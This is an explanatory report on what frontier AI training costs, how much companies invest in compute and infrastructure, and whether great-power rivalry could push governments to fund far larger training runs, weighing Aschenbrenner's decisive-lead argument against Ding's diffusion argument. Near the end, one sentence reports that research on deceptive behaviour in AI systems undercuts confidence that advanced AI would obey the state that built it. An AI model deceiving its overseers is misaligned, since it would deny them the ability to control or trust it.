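# Government funding for AI as a strategic technology, and how far great-power competition could extend training budgets

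## What is a training budget, and how much do companies already spend?

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a strategic technology, meaning one that they believe affects their security or power relative to other states and so do not leave to the market alone. The United States and China see leadership in AI as part of their wider rivalry, and both spend public money on it. But companies pay for nearly all the training of the most capable models. People who forecast AI progress have long asked whether great-power competition could lead governments to fund training at ten or a hundred times the scale the market would.

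Estimating how far great-power competition could extend training budgets requires knowing what training costs now and how much more companies would spend on their own. "Training budget" can mean at least three different sums, the largest more than a thousand times the smallest, so whether a forecast is extravagant or modest can depend on which sum it refers to.

### Training, FLOP and orders of magnitude

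A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers run examples (mostly text) through it, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. Later stages differ in detail; in reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. But every stage consists of arithmetic on specialised chips. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, and call the capacity to do this arithmetic "compute".

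The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The largest training run on public record took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros, which researchers usually write as 5e26. A run two orders of magnitude larger, or a hundred times as large, would take about 5e28 FLOP.

Developers keep scaling up because models trained with more compute and data have consistently performed better. According to *Trends in AI*, which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If these trends continue, a training run 100 times larger would come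 in a little under three years and cost about 36 times as much. A government that wanted a run that large sooner would lose most of the savings from better chips, since it would have to use the chips already available.

### Three budgets

The narrowest of the three sums is the cost of a final training run, the computation that produces a released model, not including the experiments before it. A reasonable estimate for the largest run on public record is $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion.

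A developer's yearly computing bill is far larger. It covers research computing, which is all the computing used to create models (experiments, synthetic data and final training runs), and the computing that serves customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was incurring these costs at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

A country's yearly capital spending on AI infrastructure is larger still. This is the money its companies put into long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. American companies will spend more than $800 billion in 2026.

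A hundredfold increase means something quite different in each case. The shares below take US gross domestic product (GDP) as roughly $33 trillion.

| Budget | Recent figure | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | $0.5–0.8 billion | $50–80 billion, about 0.2% of US GDP |
| One developer's computing bill for a year | About $40 billion | $4 trillion, about 12% of US GDP |
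| US companies' capital spending on AI infrastructure for a year | Over $800 billion | $80 trillion, more than twice US GDP |

A training run costing a hundred times as much as the largest known one would take a tenth or less of what American companies already invest in a single year, whereas national capital spending could not grow a hundredfold. A run's cost also covers only the use of machines for some weeks or months, while capital spending buys the machines, which are then used for years and for many purposes besides training.

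### What one final training run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, turn FLOP into dollars with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the work one chip does in an hour gives the number of chip-hours the run needs. Multiplying that by the price per chip-hour gives the cost of the computing. The work a chip does in an hour depends on its peak speed, which is its theoretical maximum, and on utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

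Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25e18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 5e26 FLOP needs about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $800 million.

Neither utilisation nor price is firm. For the Chinese companies in their study, Denain and Wu allowed utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges the same run costs anything from $600 million to $2.8 billion. (The top of the range is probably too pessimistic for an American developer. The chip in their calculations, the H800, matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and connections.)

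The formula also assumes that the chips are available to rent. The run in the example needs about 167,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures the capacity of different chips in H100s. That is $50,000 each, or over $8 billion for 167,000. Anyone who has to build the machines therefore needs about ten times the price of the run up front, although the machines can be used again for later runs. This matters for a state, which might not find that many chips to rent, even though private companies have them. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the example run in eleven days if the whole site were used.

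The 5e26 FLOP in the example is about the size of the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI's summary of its data lists as the largest known. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI priced Grok 4's training at $490 million for 246 million H100-hours. That is also about $2 an hour, so the gap between $490 million and $800 million comes entirely from the number of hours. Fitting 5e26 FLOP into 246 million hours requires 57% utilisation at the H100's normal 16-bit speed, which is high, or a more ordinary 37% at the 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu use for models trained at lower precision. The estimates may differ because of this choice of speed, or because they rest on separate assumptions about a run whose details xAI never published in full.

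The public record of training costs is incomplete. Since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, developers have released many stronger models without disclosing how much compute they used. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch's database month by month. Up to July 2026, the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the level of GPT-4 in 2023. That is a little more than a doubling each year, well short of the 3.5-fold annual growth on Epoch's dashboard, and missing data probably explains a good part of the shortfall. If the record had followed the dashboard's trend from Grok 4's $490 million, it would have reached about $1.7 billion by mid-2026. A developer may well have spent that much, but the public data do not include such a run.

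Older work supports growth of roughly this size. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs for 45 frontier models and found that they had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.1. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Pricing a run at cloud rental rates gave results about twice as high, on average, as spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its life and adding energy. For the four models whose whole development was costed, including experiments, hardware accounted for 47–67% of the total, energy for 2–6%, and research staff, whose salaries the formula above leaves out, for 29–49%.

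### Why the final run is the small part

Most of the computing used for research never goes into a released model. Developers test ideas at small scale, try many training recipes, generate synthetic data and train models they later discard. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained on a podcast that a long pretraining run is a costly bet, so developers want to know that the algorithm is right before they start one (quoted in Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

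Denain and Wu estimated the share of research computing spending that went to final training runs. For OpenAI, they used Epoch's earlier estimate for 2024 of about $5 billion on research computing and about $500 million on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. They had better data for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP in each final run, calculate its cost with the formula, and divide by the disclosed total. They matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later, because developers spend the money before they release the model. They then ran 50,000 simulations to estimate how uncertainty in utilisation, price and FLOP affected the result.

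| Developer | Research computing | Share going to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024–Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024–H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost has a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, but that is a lower bound because the experiments behind Hailuo remain in the total. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only computing it bought from others, not hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

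Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a higher share on final runs, since followers can learn which ideas work from the leaders instead of searching for them themselves. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Even with all these caveats, final runs took a minority of the money at each company, under very different conditions.

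A government that budgeted only for the final run would underestimate the programme's cost by a factor of roughly four to ten, unless it took its recipe from companies that had already done the experiments. A developer at OpenAI's 2024 ratio could make one run about ten times larger without spending more by giving it a whole year of research computing. No developer does this, because it would risk all that computing on an untested recipe.

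### What a developer spends on computing in a year

Anthropic's spending is the best documented, because the company filed a prospectus for an initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) in October 2026 and amended it in November. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million. The amended filing is consistent with Epoch AI's third-quarter figure. Mint reported in *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* that these expenses were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months than a year earlier, which implies about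 $18.8 billion for the nine months and about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

OpenAI is in the same range. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If either company sustained that rate for three to four years, its bill would grow by nearly two orders of magnitude without government involvement. It is unclear whether private finance could cover that much.

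Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to developing models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates from the first filing that serving customers took at most 27% of the first-half total, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66%, or $5.93 billion. If final training runs took the same share of that $5.93 billion as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic spent roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on all its final runs in those six months. This estimate is rough because it borrows other companies' ratios, but it suggests that single runs in 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars or low billions, not tens of billions.

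The company has promised to spend much more. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* puts its total commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power, equipment leases and data centres. Only about $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, and Anthropic has roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The rest is spread over many years, up to 20 in some contracts, and Anthropic can leave some agreements early. Either side can cancel its SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, compared with the present $40 billion.

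Adding these bills to the hyperscalers' capital spending would count some of the same money twice. Anthropic rents most of its computing, and its rent helps pay for data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already counted as investment.

### What companies invest in AI infrastructure

Published totals for 2026 range from about $800 billion to almost twice that, mainly because forecasters count different companies and different kinds of spending. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. The market researcher TrendForce leaves out CoreWeave and adds the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It forecasts $957 billion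 in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Another rating agency, S&P Global Ratings, counts SpaceX in place of CoreWeave in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*. Strategists at JPMorgan Chase expect AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off, according to *Moody's* (2026), an article in the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The advisory firm Gartner has the broadest estimates, published by Business Standard in November 2026, which cover worldwide spending on AI infrastructure by everyone, not only by a handful of large companies.

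Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with about 3% of US GDP, and the table applies that rate to both years.

| Forecast | Whom it covers | 2026 | Share of US GDP | 2027 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, in Key4biz | Five US hyperscalers and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | 2.4% | Over $1 trillion | 3% |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Five US hyperscalers and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | 2.9% | Over $1.5 trillion | 4.5% |
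| S&P Global Ratings | Five US hyperscalers and SpaceX | – | – | Over $1.3 trillion | 3.9% |
| JPMorgan, in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος | AI-related capital spending | – | – | $1.4 trillion | 4.2% |
| Gartner, in Business Standard | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.56 trillion | 4.7% | $2.40 trillion | 7.2% |

The shares show how large the spending is relative to the American economy. They do not measure AI's part of that economy, because some of the money buys imported chips or pays for sites abroad, and two of the rows include foreign companies.

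The Chinese companies account for most of the gap between Moody's and TrendForce. The five American companies made up nearly 90% of TrendForce's August forecast of $886.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). The same share of TrendForce's $957 billion forecast is about $860 billion, which is close to Moody's figure and leaves roughly $100 billion for the four Chinese companies. The date of each forecast also matters, because every forecaster raised its estimates during 2026. In January, Moody's expected $500 billion from the same six companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026). Its latest figure, published less than a year later, is 60% higher, so any estimate of how much a government could add to private spending depends heavily on which forecast it uses as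 a baseline.

Part of the rise comes from higher prices and buys no extra computing. *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (TrendForce, May 2026) attributes roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion to more expensive components, and Gartner also points to rising memory prices.

Most of this infrastructure is not used to train frontier models either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller models and other companies' products. A government that wanted a larger training run might therefore add more compute to it by redirecting existing chips than by paying for new ones.

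### Where private spending would stop

Investors keep funding compute as long as they expect the next dollar to earn more there than in other investments of equal risk. Shortages of chips, memory and power may hold companies back before investors stop funding them. Shortages aside, the first strain on private money is already visible in the hyperscalers' accounts.

For most of the boom, these companies paid for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from 2023 onwards. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, so the five companies' combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, and Amazon's was just reaching that point. If the trends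 continued, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Changing the starting date of the fit moves the combined date about three months earlier or later, and the projection does not account for any extra cash the new data centres might bring in. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

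The five companies can borrow when their internal cash runs out, and all remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life. The six companies in Moody's analysis generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, against the $800 billion they are spending this year. Moody's thinks most of them can carry the extra debt. The five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026, plus $2.8 trillion in commitments that this measure largely excludes. S&P expects negative free cash flow at all six of the companies it follows in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Moody's warns that if cash generation keeps lagging behind investment, more expensive financing could eventually slow the spending, especially at companies with less financial flexibility.

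AI developers have weaker balance sheets than hyperscalers, so their borrowing is a harder test of what lenders will accept. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic financed the $50 billion infrastructure plan it announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders supplied nearly all of the money. In the larger deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without that promise, but asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the unprotected lenders are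 also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion went into five data-centre projects, with Google backing the rent payments.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and later events support this. In October Broadcom announced another deal of this type, worth $63 billion. The case shows that lenders will provide tens of billions of dollars when a rich supplier takes most of the risk, but it is little evidence that they would lend trillions. Broadcom can back $30 billion, but not plausibly a hundred times that. Critics also call such arrangements circular, because Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and then receive the money back as payment for computing.

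Continued spending then depends on revenue, which has grown very fast. Epoch AI found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. But Understanding AI points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. Its growth also slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. Developers must order capacity a year or more ahead, so they have to guess at demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company would go bankrupt if it bought enough capacity for tenfold annual growth and grew only fivefold.

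The leading developers have been growing their compute faster than the world's total supply by taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot pass 100%. Epoch AI calculates that once they have absorbed most of the supply, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require total capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Investors could fund that only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. JPMorgan expects spending to level off after 2027, and S&P's models generally assume slower growth from 2028. If they are right, private investment will level off at around 4% of US GDP, but forecasters missed 2026 spending by a wide margin and could easily be wrong again.

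Investors also have a reason to stop early even if AI pays off for society as a whole. They count only the returns that reach them, and AI developers lose much of the value they create. Denain and Wu note that a rival that learns which ideas worked can reproduce a model for a fraction of the original cost. A rival can also train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Customers gain as well, because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Developers can therefore charge a high price for a model only briefly, even if it was very expensive to train.

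National security is another benefit that companies can't charge for. A government that values a military or intelligence advantage could reasonably keep paying for training after investors stop. But a foreign power can copy a state-funded model's methods, or train its own model on the outputs, as easily as a commercial rival can, unless the government keeps the model secret and gives up much of its commercial value.

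## Why do governments treat AI as a strategic technology?

Governments give several reasons for treating AI as strategic, but few of them call for larger training runs. For example, a government that wants its army to use AI may gain more by buying existing models and retraining its officers than by paying for a new model. So for each reason, it matters both how AI would change a state's power and what a government that accepted the reason would spend money on.

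In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of President Trump's advisers describe a race for "global dominance" and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Four months later, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) listed the worldwide spread of American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, among the country's five core interests abroad.

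China's government had reached a similar view earlier. In its 2017 development plan for AI, the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a strategic technology that would lead the future, a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

### Military use

AI can help armed forces see, decide and act faster than an opponent, and it lets machines do work that would otherwise need soldiers. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), predicted that AI would redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade (Department of War, 2026). He ordered seven projects to speed up that change. One develops AI agents to support commanders from planning a campaign to striking a target.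 Another aims to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years".

Hegseth's priority is adoption. He calls cycle time and adoption rates decisive, and wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. He promises substantial spending on access to computing, but plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are already investing. A military that relies on publicly released models can't expect a large advantage from the models themselves, because its rivals can often buy, copy or distil them. Its advantage has to come from its own data, its training and how quickly it reorganises to use the models.

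Many military uses don't need a frontier model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that large general-purpose models are unlikely to drive autonomous drones or better target recognition. So although military use is a strong reason for governments to buy AI, it is a fairly weak reason to fund a larger training run.

### Intelligence and cyber operations

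Intelligence agencies collect more messages, images and documents than their analysts can examine, so software that can analyse them all lets a state learn more. The 2025 AI Action Plan describes AI as particularly well suited to processing raw intelligence, and predicts that agencies will use it with some of the government's most sensitive data. It therefore calls for data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states.

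AI is also useful in cyber operations because a model that writes software well can find flaws in it, and whoever finds one first can exploit or repair it. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, made the defensive case in an October 2026 interview reported by Asianet Newsable. He said that AI amplifies existing threats to water, electricity, defence and communications networks, and that the United States needs to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

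Model quality matters more here than in most military uses. A model that finds flaws other models miss is most valuable while nobody else has one like it, so an intelligence agency could have reason to pay for a larger training run and keep the model secret. But the same threat justifies spending on defence, and the action plan's cyber measures are defensive: sharing information about threats, helping companies fix AI-specific weaknesses and preparing for incidents.

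Security measures can also conflict with the wish to stay ahead in AI. In May 2026, Trump postponed signing an AI order because he worried that it could weaken America's advantage, then signed a similar one less than two weeks later, according to the Associated Press article *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (Fortune, 2026).

### Economic growth

A richer state can afford larger armed forces and more research, and other countries have more to lose if it closes its markets to them. The White House's National Security Strategy calls the economy the bedrock of America's global position and the necessary foundation of its military. Small differences in growth add up. After 25 years, an economy that grows by 3% a year is more than a quarter larger than it would have been at 2%.

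AI can raise growth only if people use it, as the US and Chinese governments both acknowledge. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House argues that the bottleneck today is slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the availability of models. The plan's official summary attributes growth, jobs and scientific advances to the uses of technology. In August 2025 China's State Council issued "AI Plus" guidelines that aim for adoption rates of over 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

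So a government that cared mainly about growth would put most of its money into adoption. It might still subsidise model development, since developers capture only part of the value they create. But this case for subsidies would hold even if the country had no rivals, and it supports funding experiments and data as much as larger training runs.

### Scientific research

New weapons and industries often start as scientific results, so a state that makes discoveries faster can expect military and economic advantages later. AI can already predict protein structures and propose new materials, and general-purpose models increasingly help form hypotheses and design experiments. Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, describes AI as a defining arena of global technological competition, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order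 creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*.

The White House warns in its AI Action Plan that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments, and it proposes automated laboratories and large scientific datasets. These would be useful even if models stopped improving. A larger general-purpose model would also help scientists, but they could buy it from a company.

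Science is also the main reason given in the order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, praises new possibilities in science, medicine and human creativity. It mentions no rival country or military use. According to the newspaper, the new name is meant to improve public opinion of AI, which has grown more negative. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so "super intelligence" in official US documents now covers even quite simple systems. In the debate over a decisive lead, superintelligence still means AI much more capable than any human.

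### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A state that relies on foreign chips or models can lose access to them in a dispute, and a hostile supplier might tamper with what it sells. The *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House's August strategy for defence-related research, warns that adversaries seek to exploit supply chains, including by controlling the mining, refining and export of critical minerals. The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States and keeping adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure.

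American officials also want other countries to depend on the United States. The plan proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies, partly to keep them from depending on a rival's technology. The largest AI ecosystem would bring political influence through this dependence, because a country that has built its public services on one supplier's technology can't switch cheaply.

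US export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods or require a license for it) limit the advanced chips China can buy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, and named high-end chips and basic software among the technologies it had to master.

This reason justifies spending on chip factories, mineral processing and power supply. It might also justify funding a domestic model in a country that has none, but that model would only have to be good enough to replace the foreign one. Chip factories could eventually make much larger training runs possible, though they take years to build.

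### The decisive-lead argument

A much stronger claim is that the first state to build far more capable AI would gain a lead that its rivals could not overcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for it in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes, so he had a financial interest in the subject. His argument runs as follows:

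1. Companies build AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner called this "strikingly plausible" by 2027.
2. AGI takes over AI research and greatly speeds it up. Superintelligence follows about a year later, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts his timeline.
3. Superintelligent systems do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and compress a century of military technology into less than a decade.
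4. The state that leads can therefore defeat any rival that is a few years behind, perhaps even one that is only months behind.
5. China could win this race unless the United States secures its laboratories and builds enough computing capacity.
6. The US government therefore takes charge of the leading developers, and Congress pays for chips and power.

The fourth step rests on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. He expects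 it to defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and cheap interceptors could stop the rest.

A simple formula shows how a few years could have the effect of decades:

$$\text{effective lead} = \text{calendar lead} \times \text{speed-up}$$

A century of progress in a decade is a speed-up of ten, meaning that each calendar year brings ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two to three years is then worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A six-month lead is worth only five years, and would need a speed-up of 40 to be worth 20. For very short leads, Aschenbrenner instead argues that the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

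In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in because startups can't resist foreign spies and because no private chief executive should command a weapon like advanced AI. He predicts that the leading developers will merge more or less voluntarily, that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that the project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. Those trillions are capital spending, and so is the cost of the $100 billion and $1 trillion computing clusters he describes. If a 100-day training run costs a tenth as much as the cluster it uses, a $1 trillion cluster would support runs of about $100 billion each, more than a hundred times the cost of the largest known run.

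In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that the commission's report, nearly 800 pages long, gave no justification for the idea.

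### What the argument needs to be true

If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a one-year lead would be worth two years of ordinary progress, and rivals have often closed gaps of that size. New designs must also be tested and manufactured before they change the military balance, and those steps may not speed up as much as research. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress. He expects automated factories to remove much of that friction, so his argument also assumes rapid progress in robotics.

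The argument depends just as heavily on secrecy. A rival that steals a trained model's parameters gets the same model immediately without paying to train it. Stolen algorithms help nearly as much. Aschenbrenner estimates that America's lead in algorithms could within a few years be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, and protecting that lead would probably cost far less than the extra computing. A government that accepted his argument would have to spend on security first, because otherwise it would be paying for its rival's model too.

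Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that, without stronger security, American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily judge whether he was right, because successful espionage leaves few public traces.

The argument also requires the rival to stay behind for long enough. Aschenbrenner describes China as a serious competitor that can make adequate chips and has added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. This makes the threat more credible, but it also makes a lead of two or three years harder to achieve. A rival that believed the argument would have strong reason to speed up, steal the technology or sabotage the leader's data centres before it was too late.

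Even a decisive lead would not last unless the leader acted to keep it. A rival two years behind on the same path would still reach the same capabilities, and the effective gap would shrink once the leader's progress slowed. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use the interval to disarm its rivals or stop them from building such systems. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects the United States to enforce a nonproliferation regime, as it did with nuclear weapons. The argument therefore depends on a government being willing to use its advantage in time.

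The AI must also obey the state that built it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, lists controllability as one condition of his proposal and argues that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened his optimism about it. It also finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected the government to treat AI as a closely guarded secret, but it has loosened export controls.

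### The case for diffusion

Some scholars think it is a mistake to focus on being first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy. These technologies, such as electricity and the computer, have uses in almost every industry, but they raise productivity only after many businesses have changed how they work, which usually takes decades. During that time knowledge of the invention spreads abroad, so the inventing country's head start matters much less than how well each country uses the technology.

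Ding bases this on the history of earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading industrial economy because American firms applied machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. American businesses adopted computers more widely. In both cases Ding gives more credit to the American system for training large numbers of ordinary engineers than to a small elite of inventors.

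If AI follows this pattern, a government should spend on technical education, adoption and the power grid. A training run a hundred times larger would give the country a better model, but its competitors would soon have something similar. Ball applied the same reasoning to defence. He wrote that no modern army can function without electricity or computers, yet nobody thinks of its most fearsome weapons as fundamentally "electrical", and a Manhattan Project for electricity would have made little sense. In late 2024 Ball also doubted that much larger models would justify their cost. AI revenue has grown rapidly since then, which weakens that point, but his comparison with electricity does not depend on it.

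The historical cases are better evidence for Ding's account of long-run economic power than against Aschenbrenner's argument. There are too few of them to establish a general law, and none involved a technology that might disable an opponent's weapons within a year or two. The atomic bomb is a counterexample, since it changed the balance of power before it had spread through any economy.

### Why AI might differ from electricity

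The usual reply to the diffusion argument is that AI, unlike electricity, can speed up its own development. An AI developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. If the model makes research faster, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again. One organisation could then pull far ahead while the rest of the economy was still learning to use last year's models.

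The strength of this reply depends on what limits AI research. Automated researchers still need computing power to run experiments. If computing power is the main constraint, adding a million automated researchers would speed up research much less than in proportion to their number. If better ideas can largely replace experiments, progress could accelerate sharply.

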